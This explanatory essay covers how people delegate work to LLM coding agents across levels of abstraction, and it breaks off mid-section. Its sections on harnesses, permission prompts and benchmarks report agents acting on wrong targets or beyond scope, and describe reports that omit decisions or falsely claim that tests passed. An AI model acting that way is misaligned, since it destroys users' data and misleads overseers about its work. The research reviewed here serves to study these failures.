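# Can AI agents coordinate with people across levels of abstraction, and what does that mean for delegating work to them?

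## What are levels of abstraction, and how does an LLM agent move between them?

A level of abstraction is a description of a piece of work at a given amount of detail. "Let people get back a bookmark they deleted by mistake" and "add a date column to the bookmarks table" can both describe the same programming task. The first gives the reason for the task but almost none of the detail a programmer would need, while the second specifies a change that could be made for many other reasons. People who work together switch between such descriptions constantly, mostly without noticing, and many everyday problems at work come from a switch that went wrong.

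The same switching now happens between people and software. An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) run in a loop with tools, so that it can act and see the results. A person can give it a one-sentence goal and leave it to work out the requirements, write a plan, write the code and run the commands. This is already routine in programming. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites a count of more than 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) by coding agents on the hosting site GitHub. Whether such delegation works depends on whether the goal keeps its meaning as the agent turns it into individual commands, and whether the account of what happened is still true when it reaches the person. Research on both questions comes mostly from software work, where each level tends to leave a written record that somebody can check, while other kinds of work often leave less of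 one.

### One request at five levels

Felder and colleagues studied how developers review agents' plans. For the study, they wrote a ticket (a work order for programmers) to add a Trash folder to Karakeep, an open-source bookmarking app, so that users could restore what they had deleted.

| Level | What it describes | The Trash request at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Why anyone wants the work | People use the app as a long-term memory, and one wrong click can destroy part of it. |
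| Requirements | What must be true of the result | A deleted bookmark goes to Trash. The user can restore it with its lists, tags and favourite mark intact, or delete it for good. While in Trash it stays out of normal views and search. |
| Plan | What the agent intends to do, stated before it acts | Give each bookmark a `deletedAt` date, empty by default. Deleting fills it in; restoring clears it. Lists and searches skip any bookmark that has one. Build a Trash page. Remove items for good after 30 days. |
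| Artefact | The thing produced or changed, in this case code | Among other edits: `ALTER TABLE bookmarks ADD COLUMN deletedAt INTEGER;` |
| Actions | Single tool calls by the agent, with their effects | Open the file that defines the database. Edit it. Run `npm run db:migrate` to change the actual database. Run `npm test`. |

The first two rows come from the ticket, and the date field and the 30-day limit come from plans that participants accepted. The database line and the shell commands are typical examples. The ticket also excluded a Trash for anything except bookmarks and a setting for users to choose their own cleanup interval. These exclusions belong with the requirements.

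Refinement turns a description at one level into a more detailed one at the level below, and each refinement adds decisions that nobody made higher up. For example, a programmer can meet the ticket either by marking a deleted bookmark with a date, as in the table, or by moving it to a separate part of the database. With the date, every piece of code that reads bookmarks has to be changed to skip the marked ones. There is a lot of such code, and one participant in the study asked for a design that would avoid changing 83 places one by one. With separate storage, most of that code can stay as it is, but restoring a bookmark means putting its lists and tags back together.

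The 30-day period is a different sort of decision. The ticket made automatic cleanup optional and gave no period, so whoever wrote the plan had to pick one or leave cleanup out. Most users will never care how the database stores a deleted bookmark, but they will care a great deal if it is permanently erased before they realize they want it back. An instruction is underspecified when it leaves open details like the cleanup period, which affect whether the result is what the person wanted. Both decisions appear in the plan in the same kind of sentence, and the wording doesn't show which one the person would have wanted to make.

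Work outside programming also has levels, though not always all five. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) describes agents that operate websites in terms of a written instruction, a list of subgoals, and, under each subgoal, a sequence of observations and small steps such as clicking an element or running a search. The subgoals correspond to the plan and the small steps to the actions, but there may be no real artefact in between. Cancelling a hotel booking, for example, produces a cancelled booking but nothing a person could read through as a programmer reads code.

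These descriptions are useful because they leave things out. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) treats abstraction as the ability to ignore irrelevant details, and builds on a formal framework for determining when high-level and low-level accounts of an agent's behaviour agree. Whether a person can safely ignore the low-level account depends on separate conditions.

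### Actions leave effects that the code does not show

The table's levels as far as the artefact all concern the same object, the app. The requirements describe it, the plan describes changes to it, and the code is the app itself. An action is different because it is an event, and events have consequences outside the app.

Suppose two agents write the same code for the Trash folder. One runs `npm run db:migrate` on a scratch copy of the database. The other runs it while the terminal happens to be connected to the live database, which holds real users' bookmarks. A reviewer can't tell from the code which agent did which. Nor would the code show that an agent had run a command that clears out a folder to free disk space, or one that sends data to an outside server.

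The undo feature in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has this limit. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the software copies each file before the agent edits it so that the user can go back, but it can't do this for databases, deployments or other companies' services. Another page of the documentation says the undo feature restores only direct file edits, not changes made by shell commands. So the changes that are easiest to reverse are mostly ones a reviewer could have seen in the code anyway.

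### How the agent gets from a sentence to a command

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes an LLM agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the harness, the software around the model that supplies tools, context, permissions and memory. It divides the harness into six parts: an interface that turns raw signals such as terminal output into something the model can use, a manager that selects what enters the model's context, a control loop, an interface that turns the model's output into operations, a store for state and files, and a layer of checks that covers tests, permission gates and rollback.

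The division matters because a model on its own only produces text. Some of that text may request a command, but "a proposal is not an executed action", as Guo and colleagues put it. The harness has to check the request, run the command and return the result.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through the sequence for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With the Trash request it would run roughly like this:

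1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of what the agent may touch, the current folder and, at the end, the user's message asking for a Trash folder.
2. The model reads all of this and produces either a tool call or a message to the user. At this stage it will probably be a tool call: open the file that defines the database.
3. The harness runs the call and appends the output to the prompt.
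4. The model reads the longer prompt, which now includes the database definition, and proposes the next call, perhaps an edit to that file.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the model produces a message in place of a tool call. That ends the turn, and control returns to the user.

Bolin points out that a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. The purpose, the requirements, the plan, the code and the output of every command all sit in one long stretch of text, and no part of the loop is reserved for goals. Codex handles even its plan through a tool call, `update_plan`, just as it uses a tool to run shell commands.

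That stretch of text has a maximum length, called the context window. When a long task reaches that limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter version. In Claude Code, the summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code, but Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. This matters because people tend to state purpose and requirements once, at the start, while work at the lower levels keeps adding text until the end. For example, a requirement in the first message that restored bookmarks keep their favourite mark could be lost before the agent writes the restore function. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in a file that the harness loads at the start of every session.

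On larger tasks, an agent can add another layer by starting a subagent, a second agent that does part of the task. In Claude Code, the subagent works in its own context and returns only a summary to the parent agent. A user's request may therefore be refined twice before anything happens, and the outcome may be summarized twice before the user reads about it.

People can intervene in this process at a few fixed points. The earliest is plan mode, in which the agent investigates and proposes changes but does not yet edit the source code. Felder and colleagues describe how the agent plans a feature that needs a new piece of interface. It reads related files to see where the piece belongs and how neighbouring components are built, searches for what those components depend on, runs terminal commands to trace how data moves between the interface and the server, and drafts a plan that names the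 files to change and how to change them. The developer can question or revise the draft before implementation starts, so in the Trash folder example, someone could notice the 30 days at this point.

Permission prompts come later, between steps 2 and 3 of the loop, and ask the person to approve one action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a manual mode in which Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. For example, it shows the user `npm run db:migrate` and waits for approval. Many users no longer see most of these prompts, because interactive sessions in recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode, where a second model, a classifier, reviews the tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive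 or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to asking the person. The classifier may well stop an agent from wiping a database, but those targets don't cover a harmless edit that misreads the requirements, such as one that fails to hide trashed bookmarks from search.

The last point is the report, the agent's statement of what it did. Every turn in Codex ends with one; Bolin's example is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". He also notes that the agent's output includes the file changes its tool calls made along the way. The model generates the report as it does all its text, by continuing from the text before it. The action log is a separate record of the tool calls, kept by the harness rather than written by the agent. Claude Code, for instance, saves each message, tool use and result to a file on the user's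 machine. The loop as Bolin describes it has no step that compares the report with the log.

### What coordination across levels requires

An agent coordinates with a person across levels if it can refine a goal the way the person meant it, report upward accurately, and let the person step in at the level that matters. It could be good at any one of these and bad at the others.

During refinement, an agent can meet every requirement in the ticket and still miss its purpose. No one specifies how long to keep deleted bookmarks before cleanup, so the agent picks seven days. A user who accidentally deletes a bookmark and comes back two weeks later then finds it permanently gone, which is the loss the feature was supposed to prevent.

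When an agent reports upward, it can mislead by saying something false, such as that the tests passed when it never ran them. It can also mislead by what it leaves out. No useful report lists three hundred tool calls, so the agent has to choose what to omit, and a report that describes the new Trash page in detail but omits the seven days may contain nothing untrue. For this purpose, an accurate report also has to mention what the person would have wanted to decide.

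A user can also step in while an agent is working. In Claude Code, they can press Escape to cancel the running tool call, or type a correction that the model reads as soon as the current calls finish. But if an agent asks for approval of forty separate file edits and never raises the cleanup period, the person has forty chances to intervene, and the decision about the cleanup period is barely visible in any of them. To let the person weigh in on that decision, the agent would need to ask one question about the number of days rather than add more approval prompts.

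These abilities can partly make up for one another. If the report mentions the seven days, the user can change the number in a minute, so the poor refinement does little harm. If the agent refines well but its reports are unreliable, the user still has to check a perfectly good Trash folder by hand. Evidence that agents do one of these things well is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

### Level of abstraction and autonomy are separate choices

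How much detail a person specifies is separate from how often the agent has to involve them, though discussions of agents often confuse the two. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability and its agency. They use "agency" to mean the capacity to act on an intention, which depends partly on the agent's tools. For example, an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and low agency.

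Feng and colleagues' scale has five roles that the user can take. To show that the role can vary while the model, tools and computer stay the same, they work through one request in each role, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

As an operator, the user does the planning and most of the work, and the agent suggests search queries, summarises reports or completes lines of code on demand. When the user is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it directly, keeps some tasks and can take over the agent's part at any moment. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and carries out most of the work and asks for the user's preferences and expertise along the way. The user can request changes but cannot take over. An approver can see the agent's plan but isn't asked to comment on it, and hears from the agent only when the agent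 is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Claude Code supports the claim that an agent's level of autonomy is a design choice, since the user can change permission modes with a keyboard shortcut while the model stays the same. The claim is weaker at higher levels of autonomy, because an approver's control depends on the agent recognising which actions are consequential, and Feng and colleagues list that as an open problem. If the agent misjudges an action and goes ahead without asking, the user is only an observer for that action, even if the designer intended them to approve it.

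The two scales also overlap in one place. Moving the user from consultant to approver reduces the number of questions the agent asks and turns the remaining ones into requests to approve choices it has already made. In the worked example, an agent with a consultant may ask what the user wants from the final report, while an agent with an approver has already settled on a bullet-pointed document and asks only for confirmation.

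Still, the level of abstraction of a request doesn't determine how freely the agent can act. Someone might type "make it less painful to lose a bookmark" in manual mode and then approve every edit and command one at a time. The agent has little freedom to act, yet it makes nearly all the design decisions, because delegation gives it the authority to decide how to do a task, and a request that states only a purpose gives it nearly all of that authority. Someone else might supply the full ticket, the database change and the test commands, and let the agent run overnight with no prompts. That agent has a great deal of freedom to act but almost nothing left to decide about the Trash folder. However, even a specification that fixes every line of code may not cover which database the terminal is connected to.

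## When can a person safely ignore the levels below?

Hardly any programmers read machine code, the instructions a processor runs. They write in a language such as C, and a program called a compiler translates it. In *Coding agents as the new compilers*, Dash (2026) recalls older programmers who at first checked their compilers' output but eventually "just learned to trust the system". He thinks people may likewise come to write specifications and have agents write the code, without inspecting it themselves. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of research on LLMs and compilers, similarly describes an LLM that turns ordinary language into a program as "the ultimate compiler front-end".

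Programmers had good reasons to stop looking at machine code. The comparison with agents holds only if those reasons also apply when an agent is given a request in English. If it holds, a person can state the requirements and ignore the levels below.

### Why programmers could stop looking

The source language has a fixed meaning, so two people who disagree about what a line of C does can usually look it up. The same compiler with the same settings should also turn the same source into the same machine code. Because the meaning is fixed, the compiler has a bug if the machine code does anything other than what the source specifies, whatever the programmer had in mind. The people who make a compiler can therefore test it for everyone who uses it.

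English has no such standard. In *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits gives the example of a request to add error handling to a function. A model could catch exceptions, validate the inputs, return error codes or write to a log, and the request doesn't determine which is right.

Trail of Bits argues that even code can be an ambiguous request. It asked three leading models of the time to translate a C function that adds one to a number into Python, and all three wrote `return n + 1`. But C integers have a maximum size, and C doesn't define what happens when an addition exceeds it, while Python produces a larger number. Trail of Bits counts this as a change of meaning, which seems a little harsh, since the two functions agree wherever C defines a result. The bigger problem is that the original programmer may have relied on what one particular compiler did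 in the undefined case, which no translator could preserve because it isn't in the source.

Agents are less repeatable than compilers, though how much less depends on what one compares. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The tools were simulated and always gave the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, pairs of runs scored 0.87 on average for using the same tools in the same order and 0.69 for giving those tools the same inputs. The score for inputs was 0.72 on clear requests and 0.52 on deliberately vague ones. Differences between models on that score were too small to tell from chance.

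Those models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 among them, are now old, and newer agents look steadier. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents handle ten successive requests on each web application, Claude Fable 5's overall grade had a standard deviation of only 0.004 across three full runs. But an agent can write a different program each time even when its average grade is stable. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), models repeatedly wrote code for the same data analysis under identical settings. The versions differed in details such as how they broke ties when sorting records, and differences of this kind changed the estimated result. Turning down a model's randomness setting doesn't fix this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a study by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus of 60,000 agent runs, in which scores still varied with that setting at zero.

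Repeatability alone doesn't help much, though. Three models agreed on the Python function, but their agreement didn't recover what the C programmer had intended. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), a benchmark of improvements that should leave a program's functions unchanged, some of the agents were consistent only because their performance was always limited.

Testing suffers most from the lack of a fixed meaning. Trail of Bits describes a developer who ran Vendetect, the firm's tool for detecting copied code, and saw it crash. Claude blamed a recursive function, rewrote it and submitted the fix. The rewrite stopped the crash but broke the function, so the tool no longer produced any output. The real cause was a pair of files in the developer's project whose names differed only in capitalisation, which a Mac's file system doesn't distinguish by default. The fix worked if the only test was whether the tool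 still crashed, but it failed Vendetect's unit tests, which recorded what the tool was supposed to do.

Dash's own proposal allows for this, since he wants automated tests and also human ones, "with a named, accountable party". Nobody appoints a person to check each compilation of a C program, so his version of the comparison implies that an agent's work needs checking job by job.

Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, show how much a request would have to change before an LLM could do a compiler's job. In their language the programmer writes only constraints on the result. The system accepts a function's specification only if it is unambiguous, meaning that for any permitted input x, two outputs that both satisfy the constraints q must be the same output:

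pre(x) ∧ q(x, o₁) ∧ q(x, o₂) ⟹ o₁ = o₂

Here pre(x) means that x is a permitted input, and ∧ means "and". "The result is in the list, and nothing in the list is larger" passes, because only the maximum fits. "Empty the Trash after a while" would fail, because it doesn't specify the cleanup period. Once a specification passes and a machine-checked proof shows that the code meets it, the model has no choice about what the program outputs, and people don't need to read the code. But the programmer must already have decided the cleanup period and every other detail that affects the output, and these are many of the decisions people hope to delegate.

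### What it means for two levels to agree

Most requests will never be that exact, so it helps to know what it means for a loose description to agree with a detailed one. *Abstraction in Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2017) defines this precisely, using a high-level theory Dₕ and a low-level theory Dₗ of the same agent. Each theory specifies the available actions, when each is possible, how each changes the facts, and what is known at the start. In the paper's example, the agent delivers a shipment to a café. The high-level actions are taking a route and delivering the shipment, which at the low level become taking individual roads, unloading the shipment and getting a signature.

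A refinement mapping, m, connects the two theories. It sends each high-level action to a low-level program and each high-level fact to a low-level condition:

m(deliver(x)) = unload(x); getSignature(x)

m(Delivered(x)) = Unloaded(x) ∧ Signed(x)

The semicolon means "and then". A mapping for the Trash folder might include these two lines, where ¬ means "not":

m(delete(b)) = setDate(b)

m(Deleted(b)) = HasDate(b) ∧ ¬InLists(b) ∧ ¬InSearch(b)

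Deleting a bookmark means giving it a deletion date. The bookmark counts as deleted if it has that date and doesn't appear in the normal lists or in search.

Next comes a way to compare the theories as actions happen. A bisimulation is a set B of pairs ⟨sₕ, sₗ⟩, each made of a high-level situation and a low-level one. Every pair in B has to meet these conditions:

1. The facts match. A high-level fact F holds in sₕ exactly when m(F) holds in sₗ.
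2. High-level actions work below. If an action A is possible in sₕ and leads to sₕ′, the program m(A) can run from sₗ to some sₗ′, and ⟨sₕ′, sₗ′⟩ is also in B.
3. Low-level programs make sense above. If m(A) can run from sₗ to sₗ′, then A is possible in sₕ and leads to some sₕ′, and ⟨sₕ′, sₗ′⟩ is also in B.

Because each new pair must be in B too, the match has to survive any number of further actions.

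A theory can leave some facts open, such as whether a shipment is urgent. A model of the theory settles every fact in a way that is consistent with the theory. Banihashemi and colleagues write Mₕ ∼ₘ Mₗ when a bisimulation links the starting situations of a high-level model Mₕ and a low-level model Mₗ, and they use this relation to define two properties.

A high-level description Dₕ is a **sound abstraction** of a low-level description Dₗ if, for every model Mₗ of Dₗ, there is a model Mₕ of Dₕ such that Mₕ ∼ₘ Mₗ. This means the high-level description has a matching case however the details turn out.

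Dₕ is a **complete abstraction** of Dₗ if, for every model Mₕ of Dₕ, there is a model Mₗ of Dₗ such that Mₗ ∼ₘ Mₕ. This means that everything the high-level description leaves open is possible given the low-level details.

Soundness is what allows a person to look away. Suppose the high-level theory guarantees that a sequence of actions α is possible and that a condition φ holds afterwards. Then the low-level theory guarantees that some way of carrying out α achieves the low-level version of φ. In symbols, with ⊨ for "guarantees", S₀ for the starting situation and C for the rules by which low-level programs run:

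if Dₕ ⊨ Executable(do(α, S₀)) ∧ φ[do(α, S₀)], then Dₗ ∪ C ⊨ ∃s. Do(m(α), S₀, s) ∧ m(φ)[s]

If an abstraction is sound, a person can ignore variation in the low-level steps, because every finished execution of the same high-level steps leaves the same high-level facts. An agent could write different code for the Trash folder every day, and people who think in terms of deleting and restoring files wouldn't have to care. Yagubyan's results are consistent with this. When a model chose nearly the same tools each time, 90% of runs were correct, compared with 61% otherwise, while variation in the tools' inputs had no detectable relation to success.

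A person can rely only on what a sound high-level theory guarantees, though, because the low-level theory may rule out something the high-level theory leaves open. In the shipment example, priority shipments can't use Route B, but the high-level theory doesn't record whether this shipment has priority, so a plan through Route B looks possible. The low-level theory records the shipment as express, which means it has priority and can't take that route.

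If the low-level theory guarantees that some way of carrying out a high-level plan will reach the goal, a complete high-level theory guarantees it too. Someone who looks only at the high level therefore won't miss any plan that is sure to work, and can infer that a plan with no guarantee at the high level has none at the low level either. But completeness alone doesn't make it safe to act on a plan. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024) point out in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* that without soundness, someone still has to check the result at the low level.

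### Deleted, but still in search

Suppose the agent adds the date field and updates the lists but overlooks the search page. A user deletes a bookmark. At the high level, Deleted(b) is now true. At the low level, the bookmark has a date and has left the lists, but InSearch(b) is still true, so m(Deleted(b)) is false. The two levels no longer match, and no other way of running setDate(b) would make them match. The high-level description therefore isn't a sound abstraction of this app. If a user deletes an embarrassing bookmark before lending someone the laptop, that person can still find it by searching.

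The agent could repair the search page. It could also, without touching the code, settle for a weaker meaning of the word:

m(Deleted(b)) = HasDate(b)

The abstraction can be sound, and a report that the bookmark is deleted can be true, while the bookmark still turns up in search. An abstraction is sound only relative to a mapping between its terms and the code, so a person who wants to ignore the code has to know how the mapping defines the words they care about. The language standard largely supplies this mapping for C, but for a ticket written in English, the agent fills in whatever the ticket doesn't spell out, usually without writing it down. Even research on automating abstraction starts from a mapping that a person provides. In *An Incremental Method for Synthesizing Action Theory Abstractions*, Banihashemi, Lespérance and Mancanelli derive the high-level theory by machine, but an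 engineer first specifies which low-level programs the abstract actions stand for.

The 2017 paper also gives a test for soundness. The starting facts must match, each high-level action must be possible exactly when its program can run, and each program must change the facts as described in the high-level theory. The last two conditions must hold after any sequence of high-level actions. So deleting one new bookmark and searching for it is a weak test, because a bookmark that someone has deleted, restored and deleted again might behave differently.

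Inferring a high-level description from low-level actions raises a separate problem, because one low-level event can belong to several high-level actions. If a row vanishes from the database, the user may have permanently deleted the bookmark or the automatic cleanup may have removed it, and the row's disappearance looks the same either way. Banihashemi and colleagues show that a sequence of low-level actions has at most one high-level description if different high-level actions never share an execution, no finished execution could also be the start of a longer one, and every high-level action involves at least one low-level step. Real software often won't meet those conditions, and then you can't tell from a log of low-level events alone which summary is right.

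Nobody writes out full theories of a bookmarking app and an agent's behaviour before delegating a ticket, so the framework is more useful as a guide to what could go wrong than as a procedure. A bisimulation is also designed to compare only facts that have a name at the high level. If the high-level facts don't include which database the terminal is connected to, an agent can alter the live database and the abstraction can still be sound.

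### Dijkstra and Spolsky on what the higher level hides

In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's essay *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* attacked the idea that machines would be easier to use if people could instruct them in ordinary language. He argued that the choice of interface changes the total amount of work as well as how it is divided between person and machine, because communicating across the interface is work too. A machine that accepted English could therefore do far more than before and still leave the person with a harder job. Dijkstra considered formal languages useful because their few simple rules exclude a great deal of nonsense. Programming languages already produced error messages for many silly mistakes that would once have led to wrong answers, while he thought English was good mainly for making statements whose nonsense isn't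 obvious. He also argued that Greek mathematics got stuck because it stayed verbal and pictorial, and that European mathematics avoided this through the symbols of Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole.

Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in natural language would be as difficult to make as to use. They now exist, and people with no training in formal languages get working software out of them, so he was too pessimistic. The history of mathematics also supports his case less than he wanted, since mathematicians still write prose around their symbols, and a ticket can likewise mix English with exact numbers and tests. His point about error messages holds up better. A C compiler stops at an undeclared variable, but an agent can build the Trash feature from an English ticket that gives no cleanup period.

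Spolsky's *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002) states that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky," which applies to formal languages as much as to English. SQL, for example, lets a programmer specify which records to fetch and leaves the method to the database, yet some queries run thousands of times slower than others that are logically equivalent. In the terms of the formal account, a description of the results can be sound yet omit something the person waiting for them cares about. Henniger and colleagues' programs leak in the same way. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT 6 Astra each wrote a Sudoku solver from the same unambiguous specification, and on the hardest puzzles the optimised versions took 0.13 and 47.8 seconds.

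Even with compilers, ignoring machine code has never been safe for every programmer. Cryptographic code has to take the same time on every input, because attackers can learn secrets from differences in timing, and most languages give programmers no way to require this. According to Trail of Bits, developers until very recently had to write such code in assembly, the readable form of machine code.

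*All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions*, a reply on the blog Coding Horror, calls Spolsky's law dogmatic and says it misses how much abstractions achieve. That seems fair, since people happily put up with rare leaks, but Spolsky also makes a more practical complaint. He says abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning", because whoever deals with a leak has to understand the level below. That understanding is less reusable with agents than with compilers. Someone who knows how a processor works can help with leaks in thousands of programs, whereas knowing how an agent built one app's Trash folder is knowledge about that app alone, and no one has it unless they have read the code.

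But agents can do things that compilers can't. An agent can ask how long to keep deleted bookmarks. It can also delete a bookmark, search for it, and fix the query if it still appears. Haldar adds in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* that engineers have always built systems out of unreliable parts.

Spolsky's main example supports that reply. The internet's basic delivery method, IP, loses and garbles data. TCP, which runs on top of IP, delivers messages reliably by checking what arrives and resending anything lost or damaged. This works because TCP has a definite test for whether data is intact. An agent can likewise retry until its work passes a test, but in the Trash folder example somebody has to decide that the test should cover search. Asking helps only if the agent recognises that there is something to ask about.

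### Whether the agent has the same concepts

All of this assumes that the person and the agent mean roughly the same things by their words. But one argument from AI alignment research is that a system can predict the world well without using human categories. With enough data and computing power, it could track much smaller things directly, or group them in ways no person would, and someone would then have to translate between its concepts and ours. Asking the system to translate doesn't obviously help, because it has to understand the request first. Rewarding it when the results look right may not be enough either, because a translation can work in nearly every case and fail badly in a few that never came up in testing.

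Much of this argument is weaker for models trained on human text. They learn by predicting what people write, and they would predict badly if nothing in them tracked how people use words like "bookmark" and "deleted". They can also understand a request to translate, which anyone can type.

There is some direct evidence, though from an old model. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* tested GPT-4o by giving it detailed planning problems, telling it in English what a simpler version was for, and having it write that version. GPT-4o made almost no errors when it only had to drop a detail, such as the view from a hotel room. It made more when it had to merge alternative series of steps into one action, and it handled actions better than the facts that went with them. If newer models are also weaker on facts, they will be better at writing a delete function than at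 listing everything that should be true after it runs.

Shared concepts don't remove the worry about rare cases. The ordinary meaning of "deleted" doesn't determine what should happen when an owner deletes a bookmark that somebody else is relying on in a shared list, and tests on ordinary bookmarks won't show how the agent handles that case. Shared concepts also don't supply details that a request leaves out, such as the cleanup period.

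## Do agents fill in missing detail the way the person meant?

No instruction in English specifies every detail. People leave gaps partly to save effort and partly because they don't know the gaps are there. Some decisions about a Trash folder, for example, don't occur to anyone until the folder exists.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examined 100 real sessions with coding agents and found that in 56% of them, the first instruction omitted a requirement that later turned out to be necessary. Carefully written prompts can still omit requirements. The prompts in DeepSWE, a benchmark of programming tasks, were written from scratch and reviewed, yet *TestJack* (2026) classed 29 of the 113 as underspecified. Each of the 29 left out at least one requirement that most of the models with passing solutions then skipped.

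When a detail is missing, an agent can infer it from evidence, guess, ask the person, or stop. Suppose the bookmarking app already erases old backups after 30 days. An agent that finds this and uses 30 days for the Trash folder has inferred the cleanup period, while one that picks seven days because it sounds reasonable has guessed. In both cases the period appears in the code as a plain number, so a reviewer can't tell whether the agent inferred it or guessed.

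An agent can infer a missing detail only if the answer is somewhere it can look. Liu and colleagues judged that the project contained enough information for the agent to infer 52% of the useful requirements that people added later in those 100 sessions. For the rest, the agent would have had to ask or guess correctly.

### Restating the action in words the user can reuse

Before agents were common, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues studied a one-step version of this problem in *What It Wants Me To Say* (2023). They looked at the "abstraction gap" between spreadsheet users and models that write code. A user may know exactly what they want, but only some of the many ways to phrase it will produce the right code, and the user can't tell which ones. Older systems failed on phrases they couldn't handle, but a language model turns almost any sentence into some code, which makes it harder for users to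 learn from failed attempts.

One remedy, grounded abstraction matching, translates the generated code back into English. The system turned a request into Python, ran it, and described what it had run as a list of short steps. The steps were worded so that the system could reliably turn them back into the same code, and the user could edit and resubmit them. In one task, participants had to find how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, but the system sometimes counted the games the city had hosted. The steps began "select rows where column Host City is New Orleans", so a participant with little programming experience saw the mistake at once and pointed the system to the Winner column.

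The study split 24 participants between this design and an interface based on existing advice about phrasing queries. People who saw the steps were better at recognising a half-right answer and building on it. They moved on to a next step 19 times, compared with 7 in the other group. This was a small lab study with tables of 20 to 30 rows, and many participants already knew spreadsheet formulas.

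The idea is still good, but it is harder to apply to an agent. A person can read three steps but not hundreds of tool calls. The restatement also comes after the action, which is fine in a spreadsheet, where the user can discard a wrong column, but not when the agent has deleted the wrong database.

### Agents that act on the wrong target

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents make that kind of mistake. Their benchmark, UnderspecBench, has 69 families of tasks from the routine upkeep of running software, such as deleting old branches of a codebase, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each family is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool.

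Within a family, the environment and the correct action stay the same, and only the wording of the request changes. It varies in three ways:

- **Clarity of intent** has four levels. The clearest states the action in full, and the others strip away context and add hints that the system is live.
- **Clarity of target** also has four levels, from a full and unique name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several objects.
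- **Breadth of possible damage** has two levels. The request places the work either somewhere contained or on a shared or live system, where a mistake spreads and nobody can undo it.

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings for each family and 2,208 prompts in total. The agents ran with permission prompts switched off. A script compared the environment before and after each run to check whether the agent had done the intended action, whether it had touched a wrong target, and whether it had gone over scope, meaning that the action was broader or more destructive than necessary. A run was a safe success only if the agent did the intended action and made neither of these errors. When an agent took no action, a language model classified its last message as asking a question, refusing or deferring, for example by only describing what it would do.

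| Harness and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Over scope | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 31.8% |

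These are shares of all runs, and one run can count as both wrong target and over scope. In runs where the agents acted, they crossed at least one boundary 55.8% to 67.8% of the time. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives that range for all runs, but the correct range is 27.0% to 46.3%.

Unclear targets did the most harm. When agents acted, they chose the wrong target in 9.6% of runs if the request named the object and in 75.1% if it was vaguest, and safe successes fell from 67.9% to 8.6%. Vague intent did less harm, reducing safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%. Some of the harm from unclear targets is built into the test, because even a skilled agent can't tell which branch "the old one" means if four branches fit. But the agents could have asked, and at the vaguest level they still acted in 36% to 81% of runs, depending on the configuration.

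The breadth of possible damage made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the request described a contained setting and 64.0% when it described a shared or live one. Ji and colleagues suggest that when a target is unclear, the agent has an obvious question to ask, such as which branches to delete, while danger alone doesn't indicate what information is missing.

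The harness also affects how often a model asks the user questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex harness as in OpenCode, an open-source one. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user, though they didn't test that.

These numbers don't measure how often accidents happen in real use, because people often keep permission prompts on for this sort of work, and two of the three models are small and have since been surpassed by stronger ones. The comparisons between wordings are more informative than the totals.

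### Missing goals stop the work, but missing constraints don't

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and varied which information was missing. They wrote complete versions of 48 tasks, then made variants in which just one of the following was ambiguous or missing: the goal (the result the person wants), the context (such as which files to use) or the constraints (limits on what the agent may do or access). For example, one complete task asks for an exact count of the lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal asks for a suitable summary, and the version with no goal names the file without saying what to produce.

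Five models in four harnesses attempted every version three times, for 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent completed the task and kept to the original constraints, even when the request had left them out.

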